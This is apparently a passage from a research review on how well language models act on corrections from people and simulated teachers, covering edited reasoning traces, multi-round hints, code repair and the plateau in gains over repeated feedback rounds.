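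The tests used different kinds of planted error, but difficulty seems to explain most of the gap. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multistep arithmetic from the hard collection, 65 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with 4 percent for similar changes in grade-school maths. The 41 percent figure may be somewhat too high, since human annotators judged that the model had ignored the planted error in 40 percent of one group of these cases.

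This pattern helps people who correct models, because the answer depends most on the written steps on the problems where correction is most needed. But the experiment showed only that a bad step can ruin a right answer. To repair a wrong answer, the model has to accept the corrected step and then get everything after it right, which is harder on these problems. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, was also less easily misled by planted errors. Its tendency to check its reasoning could also make such a model more likely to override a person's edit, though Jia and Mu did not test this with correct edits.

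Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, examined the model's internal activity as well as its text. Their tasks were chains of two to six facts about made-up words, and the model wrote down the word it reached at each step. The researchers ran the model again with one fact changed, copied its internal activity at the step where it wrote the new word, and inserted that activity into the original run. If the written step carried the information used for the final answer, that answer should switch to the one the new word implied.

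It did so in 77 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 55 percent for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate fell to 30 percent on the longest chains. When the researchers simply replaced the word in the text, Qwen3-4B's answer switched in 88 percent of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text exaggerates how far the written steps drive the answer. But the higher figure is more useful to a person correcting a model, who can edit the text but not the internal activity. The lower figure matters for diagnosis, because a wrong step that didn't drive the original answer may not be why the answer was wrong, even if the model would respond to an edit there. Both figures probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, since the made-up words left the model with no background knowledge to rely on.

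Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of repair in *Breaking the Chain*. They had 12 open models fill in an intermediate form before answering, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer or a record of each variable's value as a program runs. The correct final answer followed from the form by a definite rule, so the researchers knew what answer each edited form should produce. They corrected the models' incorrect forms, introduced errors into correct ones, and asked for the final answer again.

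Most models followed the edits that introduced errors more often than they followed the corrections, which is discouraging for human feedback. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the corrections were all made on problems the model had first got wrong, and these were probably harder on average than the problems where the researchers introduced errors.

The models also followed the edits less when they could answer without using the form. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched the edited form 83 percent of the time in chemistry grading, where the grade is a sum over the checklist. It did so only 17 percent of the time with programs, because it could work out the result from the program itself. Ignoring an edit is right when the edit is wrong, but a model that can bypass the form may also ignore a good correction.

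Telling the model more firmly to follow the form helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the form to an external tool that computed the answer. So when the last part of a problem is a fixed calculation, a person who has corrected the inputs is better off computing the answer with a calculator or a short program than asking the model again. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so models that reason at length before answering may respond differently.

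Users of commercial products often can't correct the trace, because many of these products show only a summary of it. The summary may omit the step that contains the mistake or hide a gap in the argument. A reader may also object to a claim that appears only in the summary. Editing the summary would not change the underlying trace, so the user has to send the correction as a new message.

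## Several rounds with a person: what the experiments found

Many answers are still wrong after one correction. In a handful of experiments, people kept commenting for three to ten rounds. Most of these experiments stopped once the answer was correct, so they measure how often feedback fixes wrong answers but not how often it spoils correct ones. Few of them have separate results for each round, and the most complete set of results needs some recalculation.

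### Three rounds of increasingly explicit hints

In the human part of the InterFeedback benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave 120 tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Gemini 2.0. Eighty were visual puzzles, such as choosing the next shape in a sequence. The other forty were ten text-only maths problems, ten maths problems with diagrams, ten questions about code and ten expert-level questions with images. After each wrong answer, the user gave the model the next of three hints: a brief description of what leads to the right answer, then a longer explanation, and finally the answer with a full explanation.

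The published figures understate how well the second hint worked, because they give the fixes in both rounds as shares of the tasks a model originally got wrong. GPT-4o, for example, originally got 74 tasks wrong and fixed 42 percent of them in round 1 and 26 percent in round 2. But only 43 tasks were still wrong after round 1, and GPT-4o fixed 19 of those in round 2, or 44 percent. The table gives the recalculated rates for all four models.

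| Model | Right at first | Fixed in round 1 | Fixed in round 2 | Still wrong after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 of 120 | 31 of 74 (42%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 of 120 | 23 of 62 (37%) | 19 of 39 (49%) | 20 |
| o1 | 56 of 120 | 25 of 64 (39%) | 12 of 39 (31%) | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 39 of 120 | 30 of 81 (37%) | 16 of 51 (31%) | 35 |
| All four | 199 of 480 | 109 of 281 (39%) | 66 of 172 (38%) | 106 |

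Overall, the fix rate barely changed between the two rounds. It rose for two models and fell for the other two. The largest change was 12 points, and each change has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The choice of denominator also affects the paper's conclusion that 30 to 40 percent of questions remain unsolved after two rounds. That is roughly the share of questions still unsolved among those the models first got wrong. Of all 120 tasks, 17 to 29 percent remained unsolved, depending on the model.

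In round 3 the models got every remaining task right, but only because the hint contained the answer. In one example, Zhao and colleagues left the answer out of the third hint, and the model failed despite the detailed explanation.

The second hint gave the models more information than the first, but the remaining tasks were probably harder. These two effects may have cancelled out, so the steady fix rate doesn't mean that a second hint is generally as useful as a first. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to give the fuller explanation first in some conversations. They also relied on a single user, which made the comparison between models fairer but leaves it unclear how much the results depend on how that person explained things.

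### Did the hints beat guessing?

Most of the tasks had four answer options, so guessing by elimination would fix 33 percent of the wrong answers in round 1 and 50 percent of the rest in round 2, leaving a third of the original wrong answers uncorrected. The four models together left 38 percent uncorrected. They did somewhat better than guessing in round 1 and worse in round 2. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 32 percent uncorrected, about the same as guessing, while o1 and Gemini 2.0 did much worse, leaving 42 and 43 percent.

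This is a poor result, given that the user understood every task and described how to reach the answer. The guessing standard is a little too high, because some tasks had no options to eliminate. But the models didn't clearly beat it on the visual puzzles either, which account for 60 of the 66 fixes in round 2. On those puzzles, they fixed 39 percent of their wrong answers in one round and 43 percent of the rest in the next, leaving 35 percent of the original errors.

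In one of the paper's examples, o1 looks very much like it was eliminating options. It tried the same puzzle twice and received identical hints. In one run it answered D, then C, then B, which was right. In the other it answered A, then C, then D, and reached B only in an extra fourth round, when no other option was left.

On the forty tasks that weren't visual puzzles, the fix rate fell from 37 percent in round 1 (19 of 51) to 19 percent in round 2 (6 of 32). It also varied greatly by kind of task. Over the two rounds, the models fixed 18 of their 22 wrong answers on code and diagram maths, but only 7 of 29 on text-only maths and the expert-level questions. (The published table has a few misprints here, but the correct counts can be worked out from its totals.) Of these tasks, text-only maths is the most similar to correcting a written reasoning trace. Nine of its 13 errors remained after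 both hints, but 13 errors are too few to establish a general rule.

### When a bare verdict did better than a comment

The user in this experiment never said only "wrong", so we can't tell how much the content of the hints contributed. Zhao and colleagues compared comments with bare verdicts in the automated part of their benchmark. Ten small open models answered image-based questions from two tests, one of maths with diagrams and one of expert-level questions from many fields. A stronger model then told them that an answer was wrong, with or without an explanation. The researchers used only questions that the stronger model had solved and the answering model had not.

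The table shows how many of the ten answering models fixed more errors with each kind of feedback than with the other. Where a row adds up to nine, one model did equally well with both.

| Commenting model | Test | Explanation better | Bare verdict better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Diagram maths | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Expert-level questions | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Diagram maths | 5 | 4 |
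| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Expert-level questions | 7 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Diagram maths | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expert-level questions | 10 | 0 |

GPT-4o's explanations nearly always helped. On maths problems with diagrams, explanations from the other two models often worked less well than a verdict alone. For instance, the answering model MiniCPM-V fixed 25 percent of its errors when Gemini 1.5 Flash gave only a verdict, but 17 percent when it gave a detailed comment. Most of the other drops were only two or three percentage points.

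Zhao and colleagues conclude that poor feedback can be worse than a verdict with no comment, and cite Gemini 1.5 Flash as the weaker commenter. But general ability doesn't explain the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved more of the 120 tasks in the human part than GPT-4o did. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee useful comments on someone else's attempt, and the same could be true of people.

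The automated part had only one round. In preliminary tests, most models failed to find the right answer in later rounds, and repeated attempts encouraged guessing. The paper gives no figures for these tests, so the tests are only weak evidence against further rounds.

### Programmers correcting code

Code is a better test of whether repeated comments help than multiple-choice questions are, because a model can't arrive at a working program by eliminating three wrong options. The comments in these experiments were mostly about the finished program, but some also addressed the plan behind it.

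*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes an early experiment in which people could give a model up to four one-sentence hints on each of 50 short programming tasks. The model solved 30 percent of the tasks without help, 55 percent after one hint and over 65 percent after four. The first hint therefore fixed about 36 percent of the failures, while each of the next three fixed an average of about 8 percent of the remaining failures.

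The model solved more tasks with a single hint than with five independent attempts and no hints, so the gain from the first hint was not just luck. With human help, it also solved ten problems that it had never solved alone. One hint was typically enough to correct a forgotten import or a misused variable. In longer conversations, the model tended to lose track of its earlier code. It rarely managed to return to a previous version when asked, and this became more of a problem as the conversation continued.

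Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Effective Steering Strategies in Code-Generating LLMs with Socratic Feedback*, had 38 professional programmers help GPT-4 with recent problems from programming websites. GPT-4 could run its code and revise it up to five times before a person stepped in, so the programmers mostly faced errors it had failed to fix itself. The programmers had to read a known solution to each problem before they started, and could then comment for up to ten rounds.

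In 80 conversations, GPT-4 solved 29 problems alone and 33 of the other 51 with help. The successful conversations took 1.92 turns on average, compared with 2.78 for all conversations. If both averages refer to the 51 problems that needed help, the 18 failed conversations lasted an average of about 4.4 turns. In that case, the programmers must often have given up well before the tenth round, and we don't know whether GPT-4 would have solved those problems with more comments.

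In the transcripts, a second comment can succeed where the first did not. In one conversation, the programmer first suggested a type of algorithm. GPT-4 adopted it but still misread the problem. When the programmer clarified the misread condition, GPT-4 produced a program with only minor mistakes. In another conversation, advice about the overall approach led to a reasonably structured program with some coding errors, which GPT-4 fixed after further hints.

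The simple model of fix and spoil rates misses partial progress because it counts an answer as either right or wrong. A comment that removes one of two mistakes counts as a failure, even though it leaves only one to fix. A later round can therefore help if the person has found something new to say. In one failed conversation, a programmer kept pointing to the location of a bug without mentioning that GPT-4 had overlooked an absolute-value sign.

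Eighteen of the programmers said they had mainly reacted to the latest error and to how well their previous comments had worked. Only one clearly described planning the hints from the start.

*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more problems with fewer people. GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs for 300 competition problems and first tried to repair them using error messages and comments from another model, o1-mini. This raised the share of problems solved from 33 to 38 percent. Five graduate students then described the remaining errors in words, without editing the code, for up to ten rounds. Their feedback raised the share to 62 percent.

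The experiment has no proper retry baseline, but the automatic repairs serve as a rough substitute. Since those gained only 5 points, extra attempts probably don't explain most of the 24 points gained with the students' help. However, the students could consult any resource, including a dataset with correct solutions to the problems.

Even so, they had much less success with the hard problems.

| Difficulty | Solved before the students' comments | Solved after | Share of failures fixed | Average turns |
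|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 92% | 70% | 3.4 |
| Medium | 33% | 65% | 48% | 5.1 |
| Hard | 8% | 29% | 23% | 6.9 |

The hard problems took twice as many turns as the easy ones, and the share where students corrected the model's answer was only a third as large. The results aren't broken down by round, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came late in the conversations.

Yang and colleagues also marked every bug in the programs afterwards to see where the process failed. The students had found 71 percent of the bugs, and 81 percent of the bugs they reported were real. When a student identified a bug correctly, GPT-4 Turbo fixed it 87 percent of the time. However, one missed or misdiagnosed bug is enough to make a program fail.

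Some bugs were also much harder to fix through comments than others. Over the students' rounds, calculation errors fell from 25 to 4, while places where the code was too inefficient fell only from 20 to 19. Yang and colleagues suggest that when bugs persist despite accurate comments, people may have to change the code themselves.

### Comments from people who see only the result

The programmers could read the model's code and knew, or could look up, a correct solution, but most users can do neither. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) studied 35 people without technical training who taught robots by chat, mainly in simulation. Google's model PaLM 2 wrote code to control the robot. The users watched the robot and commented on its behaviour for up to seven rounds, then decided whether it had completed the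 task.

On one set of 27 tasks, the model succeeded on the first try in 17.5 percent of sessions and by the end in 39.4 percent, so about 27 percent of the sessions that began with a failure succeeded in a later round. The users also rated whether each response had correctly followed their latest comment, whether or not the whole task was complete. Of the responses after the first turn, they rated only 18 percent as good. Their comments gave the model much less information than a programmer's would have. A user might say that the robot had moved too far to the left, but the model still had to work out which line of code was responsible.

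Successful sessions usually took two or three turns and failed ones five or six, but the failed ones probably involved harder tasks.

The next table compares the four experiments. Its last column shows how many initial failures people eventually turned into successes, over all rounds together.

| Experiment | People | Maximum rounds | Success before human comments | Success at the end | Failures rescued |
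|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* | Participants giving one-sentence hints | 4 | 30% | over 65% | over 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 38 professional programmers | 10 | 36% | 78% | 65% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 graduate students | 10 | 38% | 62% | 39% |
| Liang and colleagues | 35 people without technical training | 7 | 17.5% | 39.4% | 27% |

The tasks differed too much to rank the groups of people by the last column. Zhang and colleagues also let the programmers choose their own problems, so they may have picked ones they knew how to explain. The models in the table and in the InterFeedback experiment are all at least two years old. Current models would solve many of these problems without help, and we can't infer from the old rescue rates how often comments would fix the errors that remain.

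### Editing a plain-language explanation

Correcting a database query through written feedback more closely resembles correcting a reasoning trace. Text-to-SQL systems translate ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Speak to your Parser* (2020) introduced the task of correcting these queries through free-text feedback. The system explains its query in words and shows the result, and the user then writes what is wrong.

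In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let users edit the explanation instead. Their system lists the steps of the SQL query in plain language. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it, and the system changes only the corresponding part of the query.

This avoids two difficulties with ordinary reasoning traces. Fixed rules generate the explanation from the query, so the steps describe what the query actually does. The system also doesn't regenerate the whole query, so correcting one step is less likely to damage another.

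Tian and colleagues tested the system with 24 people, who had ten minutes to complete eight tasks. With editable steps, they completed 6.7 tasks on average and got 5.7 right, an accuracy of 86 percent on the tasks they completed. With an older tool based on drop-down menus they got 3.5 right, and with one that asked yes-or-no questions they got 1.7 right. The ten participants who had never used SQL did about as well as the others.

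A simulated user who noticed every error and knew every correction reached 98 percent on a standard test. The 86 and 98 percent figures come from different sets of tasks, but real users did make mistakes that the simulated one couldn't. For example, when two tables had a column with the same name, some users didn't say which column they meant.

The experiment shows that people without technical knowledge can correct a procedure if they can read and change its steps. It provides less evidence about repeated rounds, because Tian and colleagues didn't report how accuracy changed from one edit to the next. They also couldn't get an earlier system for free-text feedback to work, so they couldn't directly compare how well their participants did with edits and with comments.

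### Medical diagnosis

No published experiment appears to have had real clinicians correct a model's diagnosis over several rounds. Two studies from 2026 come close, but neither uses feedback from a real person.

In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and read opinions that the researchers attributed to other people. The same wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy more when it was attributed to a clinician than to a layperson. When the models read opinions attributed to five clinicians, the models' accuracy rose with the number of clinicians who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same. If models respond to real people in this way, a doctor's mistaken correction would do more harm than a patient's, and a second opinion could help even if it didn't change the majority.

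In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the models received new evidence about a case in each of three rounds. The rounds continued whether or not the diagnosis was right, so this study, unlike most studies with people, could also measure how often the models abandoned a right diagnosis. By the third round, 34 percent of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round had become fully right, but 51 percent of the 307 that were right in the first round no longer were. Overall accuracy fell from 48.7 to 41.6 percent.

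That 51 percent overstates how often the models abandoned a correct diagnosis. In most of these cases they still named the right broad disease, such as multiple myeloma, but failed to add the subtype or other details that the later evidence revealed.

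## Ten rounds with a simulated teacher: where gains stop

The experiments with people rarely reached a tenth round, and few recorded the effect of each round. Researchers measure longer series by replacing the person with a language model that can see the correct answer.

One reason to simulate the teacher is to save time. When Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-3.3 on 1,189 questions from MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, 103 answers were still wrong after ten rounds. Those questions alone required more than 1,000 comments. At five minutes each, a person would have needed about two weeks of full-time work to write them, for one model on one of nine tasks. A simulated teacher also makes the experiment easier to repeat, since every model gets the same commenter with the same instructions. Because the simulated teacher has the answer, it should also write better comments than most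 people could. That makes poor advice a less likely explanation if the answers stop improving.

### How the experiment worked

Jiang and colleagues tested five *solvers*, the models that answer the questions. These were Llama-3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Each question went through the same loop:

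1. The solver answers, and the experimenters' software compares the answer with the correct one.
2. If the answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the question, all earlier attempts and comments, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full solution. It then writes a comment on which step was wrong or how to reach the right answer.
3. A filter masks the correct answer wherever it appears in the comment.
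4. The solver reads the question again, together with every earlier attempt and comment, and gives a new answer.

The loop ended when the answer was right or after ten rounds, so the experiment gives no spoil rate.

Some comments came very close to giving the solution. In one problem, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more, and the solver subtracts the 2 from 58 instead of from the remaining 35. The comment is an instruction to subtract 2 from 35, so the solver only has to do that subtraction.

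The nine tasks included competition maths (AIME 2024), four-option graduate-level science questions (GPQA), tests of general knowledge, and multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 10 and base 16. On some tasks, the researchers also gave the Llama models less informative feedback. In one condition the solver learned only that its answer was wrong, and in another it wrote its own feedback after seeing the correct answer.

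### Where the gains stopped

Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then much more slowly. Detailed comments worked clearly better than only marking answers wrong. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47 percent on AIME and 86 percent on GPQA when its answers were only marked wrong, compared with 73 and 96.5 percent when GPT-4.1 mini provided detailed comments.

The GPQA figures are less impressive than they look. Each question has four options, so a model could reach 100 percent by round three just by guessing and ruling out wrong answers. Maverick fell 14 points short of that with only right-or-wrong verdicts, and still fell short with ten detailed comments.

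Jiang and colleagues compared the results with their target, the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percent below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. If these are percentage points, the gaps are roughly 5 to 7 of the 30 AIME problems and 6 to 16 of the 198 GPQA questions.

The paper gives no formula for the target. It seems to exclude only the failures caused by bad feedback or flawed questions. If *a* is the final accuracy and *r* is the share of remaining failures that the researchers blame on the solver, that would make the target

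$$a + (1-a)\,r$$

On this reading, the gap between the target and the final accuracy is (1 − *a*)*r*, the share of all questions that the solver got wrong despite good feedback. The gap would then contain the same information as the error analysis, so it can't be separate evidence for it.

### Was the solver resisting the feedback?

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the attempts and comments on each question that Claude 3.7 failed and classify what went wrong. It attributed between 63 and 100 percent of the failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the comments were accurate but the solver did not act on them properly. Two human annotators checked samples of these judgments and agreed with 96 percent.

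The highest percentages come from few cases. On GPQA, o4-mini attributed 85.7 percent of the failures by Claude 3.7 with extended thinking to resistance and 14.3 percent to poor feedback, which would fit a split of six questions to one. On AIME, it attributed every failure to resistance, but there were probably fewer than ten.

Poor feedback was also more common when the teacher had less information. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answer, and its comments were at fault in 25 to 31 percent of the failures. On AIME and GPQA, where it also had a full solution, the figure was 0 to 14 percent. On one legal question about an unpaid insurance premium, it was given the correct option, but its comments repeatedly supported the opposite legal principle.

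One of the paper's examples shows resistance. A point lies at random inside a rectangle, and the question asks for the probability that it is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2, because it treated the region near the centre as a rectangle with sides half as long. After a comment that the boundaries of this region are generally slanted lines, Scout wrote that it had updated its understanding and described the slanted boundaries correctly, but then used a square to arrive at 1/4 again.

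Another example is less convincing. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Scout chose wheat and kept that answer after a comment hinted at an earlier crop. But histories of this period usually begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key may be wrong. The simulated teacher also couldn't name the earlier crop without revealing the answer, and there is little other help a teacher can give on a question of pure recall.

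"Resistance" is also misleading for some of these failures, because a solver can accept a comment and still be unable to carry it out. In base-16 multiplication, the filter hid only the final sum, so comments could include the intermediate products, but no solver exceeded 20 percent accuracy even after ten rounds. In ordinary multiplication, the filter hid the intermediate products too, yet both versions of Claude came close to 100 percent. This is probably because they could do ordinary arithmetic but not base-16 arithmetic, and didn't learn it from the comments.

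### Partial remedies and possible causes

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of making Scout and Maverick less repetitive. They first raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, by 0.15 in each round. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. Next, they also had the solver write 25 answers per round, discarded those that matched an earlier wrong answer, and picked one of the rest at random.

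This second method raised accuracy substantially, but not to the target. On multiple-choice questions, part of the improvement must come from the forced elimination of wrong options. Even so, some GPQA questions remained unsolved. Since each question has four options, this could happen only if, in most rounds, all 25 answers repeated options already identified as wrong.

Further rounds helped more when the solver was less confident after a comment. To measure confidence, the researchers had the solver answer 50 times after reading the comment and calculated how much its final answers varied, using an entropy score like the one in the experiment on editing GPT-3's solutions. The remaining rounds fixed almost none of the wrong answers when the solver's answers hardly varied, but about 40 to 80 percent when they varied a lot.

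If 50 answers written after the comment agree on the same wrong result, the comment has already failed, so their agreement is hardly a cause of the failure. It is still a useful warning sign. A user could regenerate the reply a few times, and if the same wrong answer keeps coming back, another comment of the same kind will probably fail too. A solver's statement that it understood the feedback is no guide, since such statements appeared more than 95 percent of the time, including when the solver went on to repeat the mistake.

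The researchers also looked for other causes and found little support for them. Solvers were no more likely to resist feedback on famous subjects than on obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Longer calculations didn't make feedback less effective, since it helped Scout more with six-digit than with five-digit multiplication. The solvers also rarely all failed on the same question. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed on, all three failed on only two.

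### Could mixed difficulty explain the plateau?

The small overlap shows that there were few questions that no solver got right, but each solver could still have had its own set of hard questions. Accuracy would then level off even if the solver stayed just as responsive to feedback, as the simple model of repeated rounds showed.

The paper's appendix allows a partial check. Jiang and colleagues had Llama-3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback and grouped the questions by how often it was correct. The table compares the questions it solved less than about 10 percent of the time with all the others. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

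| Task | Questions rarely solved alone | Solved after feedback | Other questions solved after feedback | Share of all remaining failures that were rarely solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 of 198 | 81% | 95% | 61% |
| TriviaQA | 122 of 799 | 75% | 99% | 86% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 of 1,189 | 70% | 97% | 76% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 of 450 | 73% | 88% | 90% |

Most of the remaining failures were on questions that Llama-3.3 could rarely solve alone. On MMLU Pro, such questions made up 22 percent of the test but 76 percent of the failures. Differences in question difficulty therefore probably explain a good part of the plateau.

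That may not be the whole explanation, because with feedback the solver eventually answered at least 70 percent of the hard questions on every task. It is unclear whether the solver also became less responsive to feedback, since the researchers didn't compare the effects of equally good comments in early and late rounds.

### How much of the gain comes from the feedback?

The experiment had no condition in which the solver simply tried again. Cupiał and colleagues included one in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* and varied which model gave the feedback. They tested thirteen openly available models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model taught itself and every other model, which made 169 teacher-student pairs.

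The tasks were olympiad maths problems, programming contest problems, puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the student infers how coloured grids change from a few examples. Each student had up to ten attempts, so it received at most nine rounds of feedback. On each retry, it saw only its latest attempt and the comment on that attempt.

In the main experiment, the teachers saw test results for the programs and a description of the errors in the grids, but not the correct answers. This makes them more like knowledgeable colleagues than like the teacher in the previous experiment.

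The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the prompt only asked the student to correct its solution. In the second, the student wrote comments on its own work. In the third, another model wrote the comments, and the researchers reported the result for the teacher that worked best with each student. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth, along with the average over all teachers.

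| Task | Retries only | Student's own comments | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced 43 to 56 percent of the gain seen with the best teacher. That comparison favours feedback, because the researchers picked the best of up to thirteen teachers after seeing the results. Retries alone produced 65 to 73 percent of the gain seen with the average teacher, so the content of the comments accounted for about a third of that gain or less.

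The grid-puzzle results are the least reliable. On its first attempt, before any feedback, Gemma 4 31B solved about 10 percent of these puzzles in the retry condition and 53 percent in the feedback conditions, so the runs must have differed in some way other than feedback. The average for the retry condition also leaves out one of the thirteen students.

On olympiad maths, six students reached a higher final accuracy with self-feedback than with plain retries, six reached a lower one, and one reached the same. All four Qwen models were among the six that did better. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, ended at 61.5 percent with self-feedback and 67.8 percent without it.

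Weaker students generally gained more from a good teacher. On olympiad maths, Llama-8B ended at 25 percent with retries alone and 52 percent with its best teacher, while GPT-OSS-120B ended at 68 and 70 percent. No other model solved more of these problems on the first attempt than GPT-OSS-120B, so feedback from the others may have added little. Feedback from a person who knows no more than the model may also add little.

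### Does the student or the teacher matter more?

The student's identity explained 80 to 96 percent of the variation in gains across student-teacher pairs, while the teacher's explained 1 to 13 percent. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the student's ability to use feedback.

These percentages overstate the teacher's effect because they include gains the students would have made by retrying without feedback. On olympiad maths, retries alone added 7 points for the weakest student and 50 for the one that benefited most, so students' gains would have differed greatly even if all the comments had been empty. Students still differ when the gains from retrying are removed, with the best teacher's advantage over retries alone ranging from less than 1 point to 34.

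The choice of teacher matters a lot for someone already using a particular model. With the same student model, final accuracy differed by 9 to 16 points on average between the best and worst teachers.

The best teachers weren't always the best problem solvers. Between two teachers of the same student, the one that solved fewer problems on its own got better results in about 30 to 41 percent of cases. On olympiad maths, Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, although it solved only 24 percent of the problems on its first attempt and GPT-OSS-120B solved 56 percent. Formatting or length limits may partly explain Gemma's low first score, since retries alone raised it by more than 25 points. But a teacher also has to find the student's particular mistake and explain it in a way the student can use, which is a different skill from solving the problem.

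### How much later rounds added

The gains came early here too. The first round of feedback produced 31 to 58 percent of the total improvement, and the first four of the nine rounds produced 71 to 87 percent. Late rounds helped most on the grid puzzles.

In a smaller experiment with four Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teachers the correct answers. Final accuracy rose from 19.5 to 46.3 percent on the language puzzles, but only from 36 to 41 percent on the grid puzzles. For maths, they reported average accuracy over all ten attempts, which rose from 42.8 to 47.5 percent when teachers had the answer and to 47.1 percent when they had a full solution. The answer helped most on the puzzles that teachers could seldom solve themselves.

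Some of that benefit may have come from teachers giving the answer away. In a check on maths and language puzzles, no teacher did so in more than 5 percent of its comments. But a student that keeps failing receives nine comments. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing the answer, 37 percent of those students would see it at least once. Even a low rate of revealed answers can therefore make late rounds look more useful than they are.

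### A puzzle where saved progress did much of the work

In both experiments, the student had to produce a complete new answer each round. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), models could instead continue from where they had gone wrong. Their task was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 board until they are in order. The models had to write out all their moves without code, which could have solved the puzzle easily.

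The researchers checked the moves automatically. If a model made an illegal move, they put the board back to the position just before it and gave the model up to three more attempts from there. They compared three kinds of message:

- **Repeat:** the model saw the saved position as if it were a new puzzle, with no comment.
- **Specific:** the model also learned what had gone wrong, for instance which tile it had tried to move illegally.
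- **Suggestive:** the model learned, in addition, how many moves the shortest solution would take from the saved position.

GPT-5-Thinking had the best result, solving 68 percent of 50 puzzles with suggestive feedback. It had solved 30 percent on the first attempt, after reading worked examples of a search method. Solved puzzles took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

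The comments did not improve the best result for two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini. Both peaked at 18 percent, which they also reached with saved progress and no comments. Llama 3.1 8B never solved a puzzle.

Feedback with more information sometimes led to worse results. When the prompt contained examples of step-by-step reasoning, both GPT-5 models solved fewer puzzles with specific feedback than with none, and fewer still with suggestive feedback. Schepanowski and Ling don't explain why. The test had only 50 puzzles, so one puzzle changes the result by 2 percentage points, and the pattern needs to be tested on a larger set.

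The researchers also tried much closer supervision. They gave the models a list of every legal move, asked for one move at a time, and updated the board after each. No model solved any puzzle this way within 50 moves, and GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in a loop every time. With the list, the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal, but it didn't help them plan a route to the solution.

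Returning to the last valid position is more like an in-place edit than a comment, because it removes the mistake and keeps the good moves before it. Judging by the 18 percent results, this can help as much as explaining the mistake. The method requires locating the mistake reliably, which is easy for an illegal move and much harder for an unsound argument.

### Tests published in 2026

It is not clear that newer and stronger models avoid the plateau. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several Gemini 2.5 models on hard maths, programming and reasoning problems, with a teacher commenting over many turns. The researchers checked the comments for leaked answers. Larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones, but all the models still left many problems unsolved.

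*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six frontier models, giving them a score after each answer but no comments. A run ended when the model answered correctly, submitted nearly the same answer again, or used up its text budget. The table shows how the runs ended.

| Benchmark | Correct | Repeated answer | Budget used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
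| HLE (expert questions in many fields) | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

On every benchmark, most of the unsuccessful runs ended in repetition, even though the model had received a score showing that its answer was not fully correct. This closely resembles the Llama models' tendency to return to rejected options, although the models here are much stronger. The figures for correct runs include answers that were right on the first attempt, so they don't show how much the scores helped.

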